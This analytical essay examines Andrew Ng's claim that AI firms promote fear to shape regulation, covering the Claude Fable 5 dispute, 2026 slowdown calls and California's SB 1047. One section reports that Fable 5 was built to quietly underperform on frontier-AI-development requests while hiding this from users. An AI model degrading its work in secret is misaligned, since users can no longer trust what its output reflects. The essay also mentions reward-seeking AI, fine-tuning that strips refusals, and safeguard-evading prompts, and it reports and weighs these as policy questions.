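In the week of Biden's order, Ng spoke more harshly of such proposals to the Australian Financial Review. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he said that the fear of extinction and the idea that burdensome licences would make AI safer had together led to the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of licensing AI. He said some large technology companies wanted to avoid competition from open-source AI and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

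Five weeks later, he gave the senators a longer list of incentives to promote fears about AI. He said large companies could use licensing or heavy reporting duties to "pull up the ladder" behind them, non-profits could raise money to fight dangers they had made up, and individuals could win attention and speaking fees. He acknowledged that some people who promoted these fears were sincere.

Hinton replied that his leaving Google to speak freely about the threat did not fit a big-tech conspiracy. Musk answered that the danger lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". This is a fair point about which developers need rules, though Musk was building his own AI company. Altman, whom Ng had taught at Stanford, does not seem to have replied to him directly. In May 2023 Altman had asked the Senate to license the most capable models, and OpenAI had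 said that open-source projects below a high threshold of capability should be exempt from licences and audits. By July 2026 he was asking, in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, how to pace AI in a way that "does not feel like regulatory capture for anyone". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

Ng's charge combines three claims that need quite different evidence: that strict rules would benefit some companies, that those companies spread fear for that reason, and that the fear is therefore unfounded.

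Whether strict rules benefit some companies depends mostly on what compliance costs and who has to comply. A licence that every developer needs would take a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's, so Ng is probably right about the proposals he disliked most. His argument is weaker against rules that exempt small developers. Amodei cited such exemptions in Anthropic's defence in August 2026, telling Fortune (2026) that the company tries to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training cost. However, exemptions protect open-source AI less than they appear to, because many small companies and universities build on weights that a large company has trained and given away. If a rule deters the large company from releasing its model, exempt developers can't build on it either.

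Good evidence that companies spread fear for profit would be internal documents, or at least warnings that rise and fall with the companies' interests. The public record is poor evidence for the charge. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so he held the view before he had a market to protect. LeCun, who supported Ng, made a more careful accusation. In a post to Hinton, quoted in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he said that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to ban open research and protect their businesses. This may well be true, even if everyone who is afraid of AI is sincere.

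Some companies also have a commercial interest in dismissing fears of AI. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Jensen Huang warned policymakers against "science fiction" fears of AI, almost the same phrase Ng used two months later. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI and would lose business in a slowdown.

If a memo proved that an executive had made up the danger, that would be a good reason to ignore the executive's testimony, but it would not prove that AI is safe. It would also have no bearing on Bengio's account of how a system might learn to seek reward at people's expense. Refuting that account requires arguing about AI systems themselves, as Ng did with his Fermi estimate.

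### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Ng found a better example for his charge than any he had cited in 2023. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, it wrote in the technical report that the model would be less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing the systems that train large language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the passage was on page 13 and said that users would not be able to see the reduction in quality. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation that recent models could speed up their own development. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but the company said a technical limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to break them.

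Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Within about a day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made the limits visible, but kept them.

In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), Ng accepted the model's restrictions on hacking and bioweapons but wrote that Anthropic had used safety arguments to hinder potential competitors. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools. He also thought the policy showed ingratitude, since Google researchers had freely published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the whole industry relies on it.

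The case supports Ng in one respect, because the restriction fell on exactly the people who might compete with Anthropic. But a company that sincerely feared AI speeding up AI development would also want to restrict that use. If Anthropic's motive is fear of runaway progress, it should accept comparable limits on how its own researchers use Claude, whereas a company protecting its market would restrict only its customers.

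The export controls that followed complicate the charge. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and of Mythos, the model behind it, and required a licence for any foreign national to use them, even one employed by Anthropic. Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 for everyone. Ng opposed the controls, but he thought Anthropic had invited them with what he called fear-based marketing, and he quoted Altman's jibe about a company that announces a bomb and then sells bomb shelters. If fear was a commercial strategy, it led Anthropic to withdraw its new product. Anthropic may still have had a profit motive, since companies often misjudge strategies, but the episode makes fear look like a risky way to hold on to a market.

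Ng worried more about dependence. He expected foreign governments to invest more in open-source AI now that they had seen how quickly a US company or the US government could cut off their access. Anthropic's stated position on open models is closer to Ng's than his criticism implies. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that summer, the company said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", though it wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's.

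### The calls for a slowdown

On September 12, four days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed, within a nine-hour span, slower development, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The following week, Ng told Bloomberg TV that the industry had stoked fears of catastrophe earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again.

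Constantin's own outlet, The Next Web, had found "imitation rather than coordination" among other technology workers. The researcher's post about resigning had reached 150 million views, and they copied its form, soon as a joke. Their behaviour is little evidence of how the heads of the laboratories acted, and those leaders do seem to have been talking to one another. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) describes private discussions about creating a safety body while the leaders were making their public calls.

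Coordination would not show that the companies were insincere, however, since each is reluctant to slow down while the others carry on. Fortune (2026) had already reported in July that more than 1,200 people at the leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that OpenAI had put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work. Such a delay is costly, so it is some evidence of sincerity, though a company may have other reasons to wait. They also noted that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time without a law. No company had to wait for its competitors to show that it was sincere, and this is probably the best argument for Ng's suspicion.

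Another allegation concerns advocates more than companies. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, alleged that effective altruists had planned an effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and often ranks AI among the gravest threats. If the allegation is right, it supports what Ng said about non-profits in 2023 better than what he said about large companies. In March 2026 Ng himself attacked such groups, saying that an "anti-AI coalition" was searching for arguments that would slow AI down, but in the same post he said that he respected anyone who sincerely feared extinction. Campaigners who plan together may still be sincere, and people who want less regulation also plan together.

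### Ng's own interests

Ng has commercial interests of his own. Besides his roles at AI Fund and LandingAI, he chairs Coursera, according to the World Economic Forum, and The AI Corner reports that he has raised $100 million for LearnVector, a tutoring company. Companies that build AI products benefit from free and capable models. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, he urged governments not to restrict open-source AI, then advertised a course made with WhyLabs, an AI Fund company, and disclosed the connection.

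Not all of Ng's interests favour the policies he supports. Many of his companies make applications, which he wants to regulate instead of models, although he also prefers lighter duties for services with few users, which would spare most start-ups the heavier ones. He joined Amazon's board in April 2024. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had no obvious reason to welcome his attack on Claude Fable 5.

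## The campaign against California's SB 1047 and Ng's part in later policy fights

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill of the kind Ng had warned the US Senate about. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions before the final one went to Governor Gavin Newsom in September. Ng campaigned against it in The Batch that summer. Before voting, legislators removed several of the provisions he attacked, so some of his objections applied only to earlier versions.

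### How the bill would have worked

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. President Biden's executive order had used the same number of operations but had no cost test. From 2027 a state agency could have revised the number of operations, but the $100 million would have changed only with inflation. Since computing keeps getting cheaper, a model of a given size would eventually have cost too little to train for the law to cover it.

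The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision, if the same act would be a crime when committed by a person.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan detailed enough for an outsider to check. The bill also required the developer to publish the plan, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details. Before release, the developer had to test the model for critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk.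 No official had to approve a release, so this was not the licensing Ng had attacked the year before. The developer would judge the risk itself, and the state could challenge that judgement in court.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement applied only to training and to copies of a model that the developer controlled. A company that had published its model's weights could not stop copies on other people's machines, and the bill did not require it to.

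From January 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm. They would have had to send the state attorney general a yearly statement of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would therefore have covered models still in testing, which Ng's rules for applications do not. Lawyers could still argue over whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face raised the risk of critical harm.

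The attorney general would have enforced these duties through civil lawsuits. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model with $150 million in training computation costs, the maximum penalties would have been $15 million and $45 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages or an injunction.

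### Liability for other people's misuse

In his June letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng attacked the bill's test for a "hazardous capability". Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* describes an early version of the test. A developer had to determine whether it could reasonably believe that its model neither had such a capability nor came close to having one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications.

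Ng objected that this might make a builder liable when somebody else used its model to do, for example, $500 million of damage. He wrote that motor manufacturers held to that standard would shut down or make only motors too small to be useful. He also argued that no builder could meet the standard, because anyone with a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, and nobody knew how to prevent that. Closed models were not secure either, since users kept finding prompts that got past their safeguards.

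By the time Ng wrote again in July, the draft referred to critical harms instead of hazardous capabilities. The final text required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Under a similar law, a motor manufacturer would be liable for guided bombs only if its motor materially helped people build them and the manufacturer had been careless.

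Ng's technical point still applies to the final bill, which would have required developers to consider what people could do to a model after its release. If tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon once its refusals were removed, the company might still have sold access and watched for misuse, but it could hardly have published the weights. For the most dangerous models, the bill would have restricted open-source AI more than closed AI.

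In *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) accepted that consequence. He described an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The developer's terms forbade this, but nobody could recall the model. He wanted a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to decide how much risk was acceptable.

Bengio's argument is stronger than Ng's if tests can distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Otherwise, cautious companies will hold back weights that would have hurt nobody, as Ng feared. The bill would have mainly affected future releases. Meta's largest open model that summer, Llama 3.1, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold.

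### Vague duties

Ng's July letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), criticized the bill's wording. He had read the latest draft carefully and found it ambiguous and very hard to follow, and a senior lawyer in the California government had told him the same. Developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms their models might cause, although leading researchers did not know. They would also have to take "appropriate" precautions against sophisticated attackers, although experts disagreed about which precautions were appropriate. Ng imagined a developer releasing a model in good faith and a jury deciding years later, after opinion had shifted, that the developer's safeguards had not been reasonable.

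Ng also distrusted the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Its five-person board could charge developers fees and change the threshold at which fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) brought a team under the law. He thought vested interests would lobby the division to raise open-source competitors' costs.

Much of the letter was soon out of date, because legislators amended the bill again on 19 and 22 August.

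| Ng's objection | Version he addressed | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The "hazardous capability" test makes builders answer for others' misuse | Spring 2024 | A duty of reasonable care to prevent "critical harm" |
| Developers must certify compliance under penalty of perjury | July 2024 | A senior officer signs a statement, with no perjury clause |
| Vested interests could capture a five-person board | July 2024 | A nine-member board, with one seat for the open-source community, approves an agency's regulations |
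| The regulator could bring small fine-tuning teams under the law | July 2024 | A team must spend more than $10 million on fine-tuning to count as a developer |
| Nobody knows which safeguards are "reasonable" | July 2024 | Mostly unchanged, but with a list of factors for courts to weigh |

The last objection still had some force. Under the final text, a court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its plan compared with those of similar developers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that the standard of reasonable care would freeze safety practice, because the safest defence in court is to have done what everyone else did. He made the argument in a comment on the *Open Letter*, which 228 people signed to ask Newsom for a veto. His objection is sharper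 than Ng's because it explains how a vague standard could make AI less safe.

But courts routinely decide what reasonable care means in ordinary negligence cases, including cases about new products. Bengio said the bill deliberately left the details to developers. Exact technical rules would have been clearer but would have gone out of date quickly. Ng, who complains that officials regulate technology they don't understand, would probably have liked such rules even less. In his July letter he suggested banning non-consensual deepfake pornography, standardising watermarks and funding more safety research. Only the research funding has much to do with the harms the bill was meant to prevent.

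### What a small team would have owed

Ng expected compliance costs to shut out open-source contributors, many of whom earn nothing from their work and can't pay for lawyers, auditors and lobbyists. Jeremy Howard, who also teaches deep learning online, had raised much the same worry in April in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He added that restricting open development would make AI less safe because fewer experts could look for faults.

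An example shows who would have borne the costs under the final text. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and publishes the weights. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

If the computing costs $150 million, the bill covers the model and the company owes all the duties described above. Four people then fine-tune the model on 100 million tokens of medical text. This takes

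6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations,

which costs about $300 at the same price per operation. To count as developers, they would have to use at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 125,000 times as many, and spend more than $10 million. They would owe no safety plan, audit or statement of compliance, even if their real bill were a hundred times higher.

Before publishing the weights, the company would have had to test what people could do by modifying the model and take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm. It would not have had to shut down the medical team's copy, because it did not control that copy.

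The example also supports Ng's complaint about the bill's drafting. The bill's definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the team's $300 copy is not a derivative, though combining it with other software might make it one. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted the company's duties to depend on whether someone had combined the copy with other software.

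Ng's fear for small teams that fine-tune models was reasonable in July but did not apply to the final bill. The real risk to those teams was that large companies would stop publishing weights, as a research scientist at Nvidia predicted in a comment on the open letter.

### Supporters and opponents

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to make large AI companies keep promises they had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Bengio, whose article Wiener's office helped place, mentioned the companies' commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He also argued that society does not let drug or aircraft companies assess their own work. This argument is in tension with his praise for the bill's reliance on self-assessment, though the bill's yearly audits partly resolve it.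 Hinton, Russell and Musk also supported the bill.

Most of the large AI companies that took a position opposed SB 1047. OpenAI told Wiener in August that rules for the most powerful models should come from the federal government, and Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for amendments and got many of them, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Other opponents included LeCun, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and several Democratic members of Congress from California, among them Nancy Pelosi. Employees of Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the open letter as individuals. Ng is not listed as a signatory, but he had urged his readers to speak out and told the Financial Times in June that the bill would create huge liabilities for science-fiction risks.

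Three of the largest companies fought SB 1047, a fairly strict bill, which counts against Ng's claim that large companies stoke fear to win strict rules. He could reply that such companies want only rules they have shaped themselves, which fits Anthropic's conduct better than the others'. That claim is narrower and would need evidence about each company and each rule. The companies' opposition also does not show that the bill was good. Meta published its models' weights, so it had much the same reason to object as the open-source developers Ng wanted to protect.

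### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final version 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. "We won!" Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024). He quoted Newsom's complaint that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and took it as support for laws based on science instead of science fiction.

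Newsom's reasons only partly overlapped with Ng's. In his veto message he objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, which is close to Ng's argument for regulating applications. But his complaint that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, is an argument for a wider law. He added that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

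Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires the largest developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not impose a shutdown duty, require audits or ban risky releases. Newsom evidently did not share Ng's principle that governments should leave the models themselves unregulated.

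There is no good evidence that Ng changed Newsom's mind. Ng credited others, including the investor Martin Casado, who had organised opponents of the bill, and Li and her colleagues at Stanford, who had talked to politicians. Newsom announced at the time of the veto that Li would help the state develop guardrails for AI, so her access, at least, is on record. Ng's letters may have brought engineers into the campaign, but nobody seems to have measured the letters' effect.

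### From state bills to federal policy

In 2025 Ng went from opposing particular state bills to wanting Congress to block many of them. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", but the Senate removed it. In *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025), Ng said he was disappointed. He argued that lobbyists are most likely to win anti-competitive laws while a technology is new, because companies can say almost anything about it and neither the press nor regulators can check them. He said a moratorium would give regulators time to learn.

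Ng cited Texas as a state whose regulators had learned, writing that its AI bill began with many of SB 1047's faults but that legislators scaled it back before it became law in June. The comparison is loose, because the early Texas draft mostly concerned high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and lending, the kind of uses he says should be regulated. He also attacked New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, then awaiting the governor's decision, for giving model builders ambiguous duties to prevent "theoretical" harms.

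His support for the moratorium fits poorly with his own rule. O'Donoghue's *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (2025) explained that the proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI systems and automated decisions as well as models. That would have blocked many rules for applications. When Congress considered a similar measure that November, attorneys general from both parties objected, citing scams, chatbot delusions that endanger mental health, and AI tools that behave inappropriately with children (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). These are all harms from applications. Ng had partly anticipated the problem in July, when he conceded that a ten-year blanket moratorium was perhaps "a step too far" and suggested one of about two years, covering only the most problematic proposals.

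*Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025) names OpenAI's head, Altman, and the investor Marc Andreessen among the moratorium's supporters. Altman's support also complicates Ng's view that AI companies exploit officials' early ignorance to win restrictive laws, since Altman, like Ng, wanted fewer state laws.

Ng conceded more in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos proved much better than earlier models at finding security flaws in software. The White House responded with an executive order that strengthened cyber defences and set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share new models with the government. Ng wrote in The Batch that the order was "a close call" but a reasonable compromise. He expected such tools to help defenders in the long run, since defenders can fix the flaws they find. Until then, attackers might find the flaws first, which he called a legitimate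 risk.

This was a change from 2024. SB 1047's critical harms included large cyberattacks by AI models, and Ng wrote at the time of "supposed risks" when discussing how to protect models from misuse and sophisticated attackers. His new position is also hard to reconcile with his view that safety is a property of applications, because Mythos can find security flaws whatever product it is part of.

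Ng still feared overregulation. Many US states make people train for hundreds of hours before they may braid hair for money, to prevent problems such as lice, and he thought having no rule would be better. He concluded that governments unsure of striking the right balance on AI should hold back. The comparison works for a risk as small as lice, but he had just accepted that the risk from AI-assisted hacking justified government action.

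In his letter in the Halloween issue of The Batch that October, Ng acknowledged that AI's power had given the field real problems to solve, but again described fear-mongering as a tactic for influencing politicians. The proposals that followed went well beyond the voluntary scheme he had accepted in June. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had unveiled plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories. Ng had listed a shutdown requirement among SB 1047's provisions in his June 2024 letter against the bill.
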